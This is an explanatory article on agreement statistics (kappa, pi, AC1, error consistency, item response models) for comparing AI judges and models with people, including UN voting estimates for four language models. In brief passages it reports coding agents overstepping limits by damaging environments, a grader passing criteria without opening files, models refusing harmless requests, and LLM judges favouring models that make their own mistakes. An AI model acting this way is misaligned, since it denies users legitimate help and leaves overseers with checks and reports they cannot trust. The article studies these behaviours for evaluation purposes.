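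The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model got (60 − 50)/(77 − 50) = 37 percent of the way from chance to the human estimate. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, or a range of 50 to 70 percent. The human estimate is almost as uncertain, so the 17-point gap has a margin of roughly 13 points. People probably did better than the model, but how much better is unclear.

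Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would have averaged about 60 percent. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46 to 58 percent when it rated proposals one at a time, although both comparisons used the same pairs. It scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs with proposals for different questions, which implies only about 23 percent on the 18 pairs with proposals for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the instructions had told the researchers not to focus on.

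Baig and colleagues report that the other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance, the lowest at about 41 percent. A model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent on a test of this size, so even a score of 41 percent wouldn't show that a model prefers what experts reject.

The experts' judgments may not be very settled. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

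### Which people count?

The majority's answer can be a poor guide to what a particular group wants. Suppose 60 percent of an assistant's users belong to group X and 40 percent to group Y. On some question, 90 percent of X prefer answer A, while 80 percent of Y prefer B. Overall, 62 percent of users prefer A. Three models could each look best by a different measure:

| | Always answers A | Answers A at random 62% of the time | Answers A to X and B to Y |
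|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority's answer | 100% | 62% | 60% |
| Agreement with the user it is answering | 62% | 53% | 86% |
| Agreement with users in X | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement with users in Y | 20% | 43% | 80% |
| Share of its answers that are A (users: 62%) | 100% | 62% | 60% |

The model that always answers A always agrees with the pooled label but disagrees with four fifths of group Y. The random model reproduces the overall distribution exactly but agrees with individual users least often. An evaluator who wants one rule for everyone, as in content moderation, might accept the majority's answer as the target. Agreement with the individual user matters more for a personal assistant, and matching the overall distribution matters more for a simulated opinion poll.

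These targets can diverge widely. In the UN General Assembly, a state that voted for every resolution adopted by vote in 2025 would have sided with the majority each time but opposed the United States on 90 percent of them.

A model can't match even one person every time, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Someone who gives their usual answer 90 percent of the time, and the opposite one otherwise, will agree with their own earlier answers only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A model that always gave that person's usual answer would match them 90 percent of the time. An evaluator can measure how consistent people are by asking each person some questions twice.

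A distribution also needs a human baseline, because two random panels of 50 users would differ by about 8 points on average in the share choosing A. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses such a baseline for research ideas. It gives AI agents a field's literature through 2025, has them write proposals, and compares the proposals as a set with the papers the field's researchers published in 2026. It measures how closely the proposals match the papers and how varied the proposals are, and judges both against how the human papers compare with each other. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the agents fell well short of the human baseline. They were better at finding the directions researchers would work on than the concrete approaches researchers would take.

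Evaluators need results for each group of users as well as the overall distribution, because a model can match that distribution while giving people the wrong answers. If it gave answer A to the users who want B and answer B to those who want A, the totals could be almost unchanged.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a high average score but do poorly on some communities. The benchmark contains 6,191 riddles from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. The best model solved 79.4 percent overall, but no model solved more than 22 percent of the riddles from the Lumasaba or Mongondow communities. Each community supplies about 100 riddles, so raising the best model's score to 80 percent in both would add only about 2 points to its overall score.

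Riddles have correct answers, so these scores measure knowledge and reasoning rather than shared preferences. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed about a fifth of the gap, so language explains only part of it. A model that doesn't understand a community's references may also misjudge what its members want, but agreement on preferences would need a separate test.

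Such a test would also need enough people from each group. One or two writers typically produced all of a community's riddles, and other native speakers checked them. That can work for riddles, because a speaker can verify the answer. But one or two people can't show how preferences vary within their community, and a model that matched them might still disagree with most of its members.

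## When does correcting for chance itself mislead?

Kappa subtracts the agreement that two judges' base rates would produce anyway, which can make a high agreement rate look worthless. Suppose a person and a model answer yes or no to 100 items in each of three pools. In each pool, they agree on 90 items, the person alone says yes to five, and the model alone says yes to five.

| | Balanced pool | Mostly-yes pool | Nearly-all-yes pool |
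|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only one says yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% | 90.5% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** | **−0.05** |

The judges disagree ten times in every pool, but independent judges would disagree on average 50 times in the balanced pool, 18 times in the mostly-yes pool and 9.5 times in the nearly-all-yes pool. Pi gives the same three results as kappa because the two judges have equal base rates.

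Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990. Statisticians still dispute which of the two numbers is misleading. Häge argues that it is the uncorrected percentage, but notes that the literature on raters has usually said it is kappa.

The paradox often appears in AI evaluations, where one answer can be very rare. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five language models sort malicious requests into those asking for code and those asking for knowledge. In four of its collections, the consensus label was "code" for all or nearly all of the requests. Average agreement in these collections ranged from 85.0 to 98.9 percent, but kappa was uninformative. If a collection has no requests for knowledge, it can't be used to test whether the models can tell the two kinds apart.

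Kappa is least informative when one judge gives every item the same answer. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media commentary, had two people check samples of an automated system's output. Kappa was exactly 0 where one of them chose the same answer throughout. It would have been 0 whether they agreed on 99 percent of the items or 10 percent, as with the grader that passed every criterion without opening a file.

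In other cases, a kappa near zero is a real warning. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, compared LLM judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 on a metric for reading files, but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment and −0.02 on exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to the rarity of these violations. But a negative kappa means that the judge and the annotators agreed on fewer violations than expected by chance. If each flagged 10 of 500 cases, they would share 0.2 cases on average by chance, so a negative kappa would mean they shared none. There are too few violations to show that the judge is bad at finding them, but the scores provide no evidence that it is good at it.

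### Does AC1 solve the paradox?

The best-known alternative is AC1, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presented as a more stable index. If there are two possible answers and m is the judges' average base rate, then:

AC1 = (agreement rate − 2m(1 − m)) / (1 − 2m(1 − m))

In the nearly-all-yes pool, m is 0.95, so the expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89, compared with 0.88 in the mostly-yes pool and 0.80 in the balanced one. AC1 rises as the answers become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

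The term 2m(1 − m) is the expected disagreement in Scott's pi, but AC1 uses it as the expected agreement. One interpretation is that judges guess on a share 4m(1 − m) of the items and their guesses match half the time. That share is 100 percent when the answers are balanced. It falls close to zero when nearly every answer is yes, so AC1 then corrects for hardly any chance agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed one half, even if some of the judges answer at random.

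The two moderators who each flagged a random 5 percent of a chatbot's replies agreed on 90.5 percent of all the replies, but only by chance. Their kappa is 0, yet their AC1, which is also meant to correct for chance, is 0.90.

Supporters of AC1 value its stability. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two indices on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients and found AC1 more stable. In simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, according to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026).

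Kappa's instability is a problem in small samples. In the mostly-yes pool, the judges both say no to only five items. If they had both said yes to three of those, kappa would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.23, while AC1 would have stayed between 0.88 and 0.89. But those five items are the only evidence that the judges recognize the same exceptions, and AC1 is stable because it gives them little influence. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites an objection by Vach and Gerke (2023) that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original measure.

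Another substitute is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of LLM judges, reported it alongside AC1 and the agreement rate. The study left out kappa because its validation sets were deliberately lopsided. With two possible answers, PABAK equals the S score, so Häge's criticism of S applies to it too.

### When is a shared base rate a shared preference?

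Suppose the nearly-all-yes pool consists of 100 requests for help with serious crimes, and "yes" means that a judge would refuse. The person and the model each refuse 95, with no exceptions in common. Both refuse almost every harmful request, which may be the preference the developer most wants them to share. Their kappa is still −0.05, slightly below chance level, because kappa discounts the agreement expected from their high refusal rates and measures only whether they make the same exceptions.

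However, a model that refuses 95 percent of all requests, harmful or not, could produce the same table. The evaluator can distinguish the two models by adding 100 harmless requests, all of which the person would answer:

| | Model that refuses only harmful requests | Model that refuses 95% of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful requests: kappa | −0.05 | −0.05 |
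| Harmful requests: AC1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All 200 requests: agreement | 95% | 47.5% |
| All 200 requests: kappa | 0.90 | 0.00 |

On the harmful requests alone, kappa is too low for the model that shares the person's preference, and AC1 is too high for the model that refuses almost everything. Neither formula can correct for the missing harmless requests. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a university teaching page, recommends balancing the two kinds of case when planning a study. Balancing makes kappa more informative about whether judges can tell the cases apart, but the pool no longer matches the mix of requests that users send.

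An evaluator can also edit items to see whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to seven LLM judges that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers set the cutoffs so that the judges kept at least 90 percent of their verdicts after edits that shouldn't matter. The judges kept 94.5 percent, but changed their verdict after only 31.9 percent of the edits that altered the correct answer. A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would have scored 100 percent on the first measure and 0 percent on the second.

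### Why did the case for pi become a case for kappa?

Two judges' base rates can also differ. In 2011, Häge argued for using pi on UN votes, on the assumption that such a difference reflects the states' preferences and should count as disagreement.

Five years later, Häge and Hug chose kappa for the same kind of data. They argued that how often a state votes a certain way depends mainly on the agenda. If the Assembly adopts many resolutions on the Middle East in one year, the United States may vote against France more often than usual, even though neither government has changed its views.

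An example shows how far kappa solves this. Suppose France votes yes and the United States votes no on every Middle East resolution. On all other resolutions they vote the same way, yes on half and no on the other half.

| Middle East share of the votes | Agreement rate | Pi | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The governments' preferences are the same in both rows, but pi falls by 0.60 and kappa by 0.49. Häge and Hug claim only that chance correction moderates the effects of a changing agenda, and here it removes less than a fifth of the fall in pi.

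Häge and Hug also compare several other ways of estimating chance. In their artificial example of ten resolutions, the United States and the Soviet Union have an observed disagreement of 0.40:

| Assumption about how states vote by chance | Expected disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes half the time, no half the time (S) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Yes, no and abstain a third of the time each | 0.44 | 0.10 |
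| At the average rates of all the states | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| At the average rates of the two states (pi) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| At each state's own rates (kappa) | 0.42 | 0.05 |

*Multi-Label Agreement* explains that researchers never observe chance agreement directly. They calculate it from a model of how judges would have answered without the kind of agreement the researchers want to measure. The same votes can therefore show mild similarity or none, depending on what the model assumes.

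With AI, the cause may differ from one model to the next. Suppose a model turns down 30 percent of requests and a person would turn down 10 percent. Kappa is the better choice if the model turns down the extra 20 percent because it can't open the attached files, just as Luxembourg has few allies because it can't defend distant countries. Pi is better if the model turns them down because it considers them harmful. If the evaluator happened to choose many requests on the one subject where the model is stricter, neither index corrects for that. The table of answers looks the same in all three cases, so the evaluator has to find the cause another way, such as by reading the refusals.

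### What if answers can be right or wrong?

When items have correct answers, two accurate judges must agree often. Suppose two judges each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time, so they agree on 82 percent. If yes and no are correct equally often, kappa is 0.64. That kappa comes entirely from the judges' accuracy, not from any tendency to make the same mistakes.

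In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) dealt with this by marking each answer right or wrong and calculating kappa from those labels. They called the result error consistency. For the two judges above, expected agreement is also 82 percent, so error consistency is 0.

Geirhos and colleagues used it to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks. The people and networks classified the same line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed images. Networks that scored better on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like mistakes. These were image classifiers available in 2020, so the results may not hold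 for current models.

Error consistency is also subject to the kappa paradox. Two judges who each make five mistakes on 100 items, none of them shared, score −0.05, and a single shared mistake would raise this to 0.16. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges on items where their accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level.

Another weakness is that two different wrong answers to the same question count as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that avoids this, called CAPA. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that give an option 49 and 51 percent count as nearly alike, even though their top choices may differ. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is:

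a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If both are 0.80 and each question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. Agreement among several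 LLM judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent judges, because the LLMs may all be making the same mistake.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that compare judges' mistakes. If one judge mistakes bears for cats and another mistakes them for books, the two can have the same accuracy but very different errors. "Misclassification agreement" is kappa calculated from the judges' wrong answers on items that both got wrong. "Class-level error similarity" compares the overall pattern of each judge's errors, such as how often it calls a bear a cat. It needs only totals, so researchers can apply it to older results that no longer include individual answers.

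Xu and colleagues tested the measures on image and video datasets, 14 of which included human answers. Mistakes tended to be more alike between two people or two models than between a person and a model, although this varied between datasets and measures. Both measures also correlated with similarity in the models' internal representations, which suggests that shared mistakes partly reflect how systems reach their answers.

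### Can these measures work without an answer key?

Because preferences have no answer key, an evaluator can use the majority's answer as a reference and count each departure from it as an "error." Error consistency then measures whether a model and a person depart from the majority on the same items. The evaluator must compute the majority from other people's answers, because including the person's own would bias the result.

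Suppose a person departs from the majority on 30 of 100 items. A model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with the person 70 percent of the time, but its error consistency is 0. A second model also departs from the majority on 30 items, 20 of which are the same as the person's. It agrees with the person 80 percent of the time, and its error consistency is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52. The agreement rates differ by only 10 points, but error consistency shows that only the second model shares any of the person's unusual views.

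Misclassification agreement is less useful when there are only two replies to choose from, because two judges who both depart from the majority must pick the same one. It could work for survey questions with several options.

The main difficulty is deciding which agreement to subtract. On an arithmetic test, two judges agree because both get the right answers, so a researcher comparing their methods has good reason to remove that agreement. But if a person and a model both prefer kind replies to cruel ones, their agreement with the majority is part of what they share. Error consistency removes it, so a low score shows that the model doesn't share the person's individual tastes but can't show that it lacks ordinary human ones.

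### Which index answers which question?

| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How often do two judges give the same answer on this pool? | Agreement rate |
| Is one judge stricter than the other? | Each judge's base rate |
| Do they distinguish between items in the same way, leaving aside how strict each is? | Kappa |
| Do they distinguish in the same way and with the same strictness? | Pi |
| Does the model notice the rare cases that a person notices? | Share of the person's rare answers that the model matches |
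| Do they make the same mistakes, or depart from the majority together? | Error consistency |
| When both are wrong, do they choose the same wrong answer? | Misclassification agreement |

These figures can rank the same judges differently. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two hospital raters with a senior colleague on 1,170 decisions about whether a given reason for using a catheter applied to a patient. The published percentages imply that the senior colleague said yes in only about 11 percent of cases.

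| Compared with the senior rater | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| Kappa | 0.630 | 0.707 |
| AC1 | 0.885 | 0.925 |
| Share of the senior rater's yes answers matched | 82% | 75% |

Rater 2 has the higher agreement rate, kappa and AC1, but missed more of the cases in which the senior rater said yes.

Many researchers translate such scores into words using a scale by Landis and Koch, in which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate," 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect." By this scale, both hospital raters have substantial agreement with the senior rater if the researcher reports kappa, but almost perfect agreement if the researcher reports AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cutoffs were arbitrary,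 according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

Even with kappa alone, the words don't carry over from one item pool to another. Suppose two judges each correctly identify 95 percent of harmful replies and 95 percent of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5 percent of replies in every pool, but kappa depends on how many of the replies are harmful:

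| Harmful share of the pool | Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | Almost perfect |
| 20% | 0.73 | Substantial |
| 5% | 0.45 | Moderate |
| 1% | 0.14 | Slight |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. Two less accurate judges, each right 92 percent of the time, would have a kappa of 0.71 on the balanced pool. That counts as substantial agreement on the scale, while the better judges' agreement counts as moderate on a pool where 5 percent of the replies are harmful.

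## Can preferences be estimated instead of counting agreements?

The agreement rate counts every match equally, although a match on a contested item reveals much more about two judges' preferences than a match on an item that everyone accepts. An item response model weighs items by how much they reveal. It uses many judges' answers to estimate the properties of each item and each judge's ideal point, or position on a scale of underlying preference. Educational researchers developed these models for exams, where the position is a student's ability. Political scientists apply them to votes, and AI researchers now apply them to test results.

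For yes-or-no answers, the usual formula is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the judge's ideal point. The item's cutpoint, b, is the position at which a judge is equally likely to say yes or no. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates judges on either side of the cutpoint. Georg Rasch's 1960 version gives every item the same discrimination, while the later two-parameter version lets it vary. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the two-parameter version for AI benchmarks.

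Suppose people judge whether a chatbot should help with various requests, on a scale that runs from cautious to permissive:

| Request | a | b | Yes from a cautious judge (θ = −1) | Yes from a permissive judge (θ = 1) | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to pick a lock | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Give a recipe for soup | 2 | −4 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 0.0013 |
| Answer in rhyme | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% | 0.01 |

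The last column gives the information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how precisely an answer locates a judge. P is the probability of a yes. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half and close to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For the soup recipe, P is 0.99966, so the information is 4 × 0.99966 × 0.00034 = 0.0013. It would take about 750 such requests to locate a judge as precisely as one request about lock picking. People also divide over the rhyme, but their answers depend little on how permissive they are, so it would take 100 requests of that kind to match one about locks.

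The standard error of a judge's estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 25 requests like the one about locks, it is 0.20 for a judge at position 0. Adding 900 soup recipes lowers it only to 0.195. If two judges matched on 15 of the 25 original requests and on all 900 recipes, adding the recipes would raise their agreement rate from 60 to 98.9 percent.

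Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most probable. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale has no natural zero or unit. The researcher has to fix both, for instance by setting the judges' average position to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. A distance of 1 between two judges is then one standard deviation of the group's positions. It doesn't show how much the two have in common, because a group that differs only over lock picking and one that differs over murder would both have a standard deviation of 1.

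### Estimating positions from UN votes

Bailey and colleagues adapted this approach to the General Assembly, where states can also abstain. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gives the basic equation:

Z = βθ + random noise

Z is a state's support for a resolution, and β is the resolution's discrimination, which is negative if the resolution appeals to states at the lower end of the scale. Each resolution has two cutpoints, and a state votes no if Z is below the lower one, abstains if Z is between them, and votes yes if Z is above the upper one. If β is 1 and the cutpoints are −0.5 and 0.5, a state at 1 on the scale has a 69 percent chance of voting yes, a 24 percent chance of abstaining and a 7 percent chance of voting no. The cutpoints differ between resolutions, so researchers don't have to assume, as Lijphart did, that an abstention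 is always midway between yes and no.

Comparing different years is harder. Suppose a state supports half of the resolutions one year and 80 percent the next. In the yes-or-no formula with a discrimination of 1, the state could have moved up the scale by 1.4, or every cutpoint could have dropped by 1.4. The votes fit both explanations equally well.

Bailey and colleagues solved this with linking items, resolutions that the Assembly votes on again in nearly the same words. They found 799 pairs, according to Chupilkin, and assumed that both resolutions in a pair had the same cutpoints and discrimination. If the state in the example still splits evenly on repeated resolutions, its position hasn't changed and the new resolutions were easier to support. The method also assumes that a state's position in one session is probably close to its position in the previous one.

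Without shared questions, researchers have to make stronger assumptions. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) combined surveys from 155 countries, some of which shared no questions with the rest. To identify which answers were liberal and which were conservative, the researchers had a language model answer the questions as people with known political positions. This established the direction of each unlinked survey's scale, but the researchers still had to set its zero and unit by assumption.

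Bailey and colleagues' estimates cover 1946 to 2012 and place states on a single scale of support for the US-led liberal international order. *Who Votes with China, and Who Votes with the U.S. and Europe* (2018), a blog post on UN voting, reports that one of their main reasons for abandoning older measures was that these showed the United States and the Soviet Union voting more alike during parts of the Cold War than afterwards. A change in the agenda can produce that result even if neither country's preferences change.

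Placing countries on a scale of positions gives more plausible results. *Ideology in the United Nations General Assembly*, a course page from Game Theory 101, puts the United States and the Soviet Union at opposite ends during the Cold War. It puts Russia between New Zealand and Japan in 1992, before Russia drifted away again. Häge offered the same kind of evidence for kappa, that the results match what historians would expect.

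Gartzke's *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000) describes a debate over whether democracies rarely fight each other because they are democracies or because they have little to fight about. Häge, and later Bailey and colleagues, each reran an analysis of Gartzke's and reported that the choice of preference measure affects the conclusion.

Gallop and Minhas combined votes and alliances to predict conflict, using a network model that also includes indirect ties between states. Its predictions for data not used to build it were "decisively" better than those of models using ideal points or S scores.

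### How much rests on the assumptions?

Häge and Hug accept that changes in the agenda distort agreement measures, but object to the assumptions Bailey and colleagues make to avoid this, including that a single dimension is enough to describe foreign policy. S and kappa don't require the researcher to choose a number of dimensions.

Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a second dimension. They found a stable one from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, the conflict between rich and poor countries. It owed much to the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77's control of the agenda. Before and after that period, the second dimension was sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret. They conclude that using only one dimension loses little in most applications, but that researchers studying a particular subject,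 such as the Middle East or arms control, may need separate estimates for it.

Another assumption is that a linking item means the same thing each time. A government might vote differently on an identical text about nuclear testing because it has since built a bomb, or because the text now affects an ally. Häge and Hug cite two studies that examined similar methods in research on the US Congress and found that the necessary assumptions almost never held.

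Leaving out linking items can also distort the estimates. *Bridge Ideal Points*, Bailey's page on similar estimates for the US Supreme Court, criticizes a widely used set of scores based on the assumption that the cutpoints of cases follow the same distribution every year. Those scores show the court reaching a conservative peak in the early 1970s, around the time it legalized abortion. Imperfect links may still be better than assuming that each year's cases are equally easy for a conservative to support.

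Häge and Hug's third objection is that ideal points ignore resolutions adopted by consensus. The information formula partly answers this, since a resolution that every state truly supports provides almost no information about their relative positions. But if some governments hid their objections, the omitted resolutions might have been among the most informative. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) instead uses the lists of states that sponsored each draft, and a resolution can have sponsors even if nobody asks for a vote.

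The estimates also depend on which votes a researcher includes. In the *Online Supplementary Material to Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, Fjelstul and colleagues ran Bailey and colleagues' code on their own, fuller record of votes. Within each session, the new and old positions were almost perfectly correlated, but a correlation can't detect a shift between the two scales. An old estimate of 0 corresponds to about −1.08 on the new scale in the first session and to 0.12 in the 74th.

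This affected a study by Clark and Dolan of whether the World Bank imposes more conditions on loans to countries whose positions are far from that of the United States:

| Effect of distance from the US on | Old ideal points (standard error) | New ideal points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 0.117 (0.035) | 0.057 (0.109) |
| Number of categories the conditions cover | 0.108 (0.040) | 0.174 (0.087) |

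With the new ideal points, the effect on the number of conditions is no longer statistically significant, and the effect on the number of categories is larger but less certain. The new figures aren't necessarily better, because researchers calculate ideal points by simulation, and Fjelstul and colleagues note that theirs showed no sign of settling on stable values.

### Placing people and models on one scale

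An evaluator can put people and AI models on the same scale by giving them the same items. The evaluator estimates the items' cutpoints and discriminations from the people's answers, then finds the position that makes each model's answers most probable.

Building the scale only from people's answers keeps it tied to how people's preferences differ. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyzed language models' answers to dozens of questionnaires and found that the main dimension along which the answers varied had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with a score for giving socially desirable answers. A scale built from the models' answers might therefore mostly rank models by how good they make themselves look.

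Suppose people's answers have produced five requests with cutpoints at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, ranging from one that most people would want a chatbot to help with to one that few would. Each has a discrimination of 2. When discriminations are equal, a judge's estimated position depends only on the number of yes answers:

| Yes answers | Estimated position |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
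| 4 | 1.6 |

A judge who says yes to all five requests or to none has no finite estimate, because moving the estimate further toward that extreme always improves the fit. For a judge with three yes answers, the standard error is 0.71, so five requests can't reliably distinguish that judge from one with two yes answers. With 20 requests at each cutpoint, the standard error would be 0.16.

A position can still be meaningless. The table below shows two models that each say yes three times:

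| Cutpoint | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes at position 0.5 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model D | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Models C and D both have an estimated position of 0.5. A person at that position would give exactly Model C's answers 48 percent of the time and exactly Model D's about three times in a million. No position on the human scale describes Model D, because it would refuse the requests that almost everyone accepts and help with the ones that almost everyone refuses.

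### Checking whether a model fits the scale

A person-fit check finds cases like Model D. For each answer, the evaluator divides the probability of the opposite answer by the probability of the answer the judge gave. If yes has a 95 percent probability, a yes scores 0.05/0.95 = 0.05 and a no scores 0.95/0.05 = 19. These scores are squared residuals, and they average about 1 for judges who fit the scale. Model C averages 0.17, which isn't unusual for only five items, and Model D averages 38.

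With five requests, a simple agreement rate would also expose Model D, which matches Model C only once, but with a larger pool it might not. Suppose 99 percent of people at a certain position give the likely answer on each of 80 items, and 60 percent give it on each of another 20. A model that gives the likely answer on 90 of the 100 items has an average squared residual of 1.2 if nine of its ten departures are on the 60 percent items, and 10.0 if all ten are on the 99 percent items.

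The evaluator can decide which scores are too high by running the same check on people whose answers weren't used to build the scale. If 1,000 of them all score below 3, a model that scores 10 makes departures unlike those of anyone in the sample.

A bad fit can also mean that the items work differently for models and people. The conditions that *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* lists for comparing scores across groups include having items that work the same way in each group and having the right number of dimensions. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question about "killing" a computer process because of that word. The evaluator would see a large residual on that item, and might find that the refusal came from a misunderstanding and had little to do with caution.

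### Four language models vote in the General Assembly

Chupilkin has applied the UN methods directly to AI, so the case for using them there no longer rests only on the data having a similar form. Chupilkin gave four language models the texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the Assembly adopted by recorded vote between 1946 and 2025. The models had to judge each text by its content, without representing any country, and answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose". Chupilkin then added their answers to 841,403 votes by states and estimated the positions of models and states together. The table compares the models with the five permanent members of the Security Council. Its S scores use a version of the index that runs from 0 to 1.

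| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions supported, 1946–2025 | 97.3% | 88.5% | 77.8% | 37.8% |
| Highest S score, 2001–2025 | China, 0.893 | China, 0.850 | China, 0.838 | France, 0.657 |
| Nearest ideal point, 2001–2025 | Russia, 0.248 away | Russia, 0.144 away | Russia, 0.182 away | France, 0.408 away |
| Distance from the United States | 2.411 | 2.269 | 2.005 | 1.459 |

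The S score and the ideal point give different answers for three of the four models. Chupilkin explains that China and these three models all support a very large share of adopted resolutions, which automatically raises the models' S scores with China. A respondent that supported every resolution without reading it would score between 0.85 and 0.96 with China, which supported 84.8 percent of them. Ideal points give more weight to the resolutions that divide states.

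All four models were farthest from the United States, including the three that American companies built. Chupilkin repeated the analysis using Bailey and colleagues' original data and code where possible. The states' positions correlated at 0.987 with the published ones, and each model's nearest permanent member stayed the same.

But the counts suggest that some of these positions reflect a habit of approving or rejecting resolutions. Chupilkin picked out 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. Subtracting the models' votes on these from their totals gives their support for the rest:

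| Share supported | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opposed, China and Russia supported | 96.1% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 36.1% |
| The other 3,451 resolutions | 98.1% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 38.9% |

GPT-5's support differed by 2 points between the two groups and DeepSeek's by 3, so their answers barely depended on this division between the great powers. GPT-5 approved nearly every resolution, while DeepSeek opposed 44.8 percent of them. Claude Sonnet's support was 20 points lower on the resolutions the United States opposed, which makes its position more informative.

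An item response model can give a precise position even to a respondent that never reads the items. Suppose half of the adopted resolutions appeal to states below 1 on the scale and the other half to states above −1, with discriminations of −2 and 2 respectively. A respondent that always says yes is placed at 0, because a state there has an 88 percent chance of supporting either kind. With 100 resolutions, the standard error is only 0.15. The average squared residual in the person-fit check is 0.14, far below 1. A very low average is therefore also a warning, because it means the answers are more predictable than those of any real state at that position.

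Chupilkin acknowledges that the collection contains only adopted resolutions, which makes high support less surprising. An evaluator could test whether a model tends to approve any text it is given by adding texts that propose the opposite of these resolutions. A model that supports both a resolution and its opposite has shown no preference between them.

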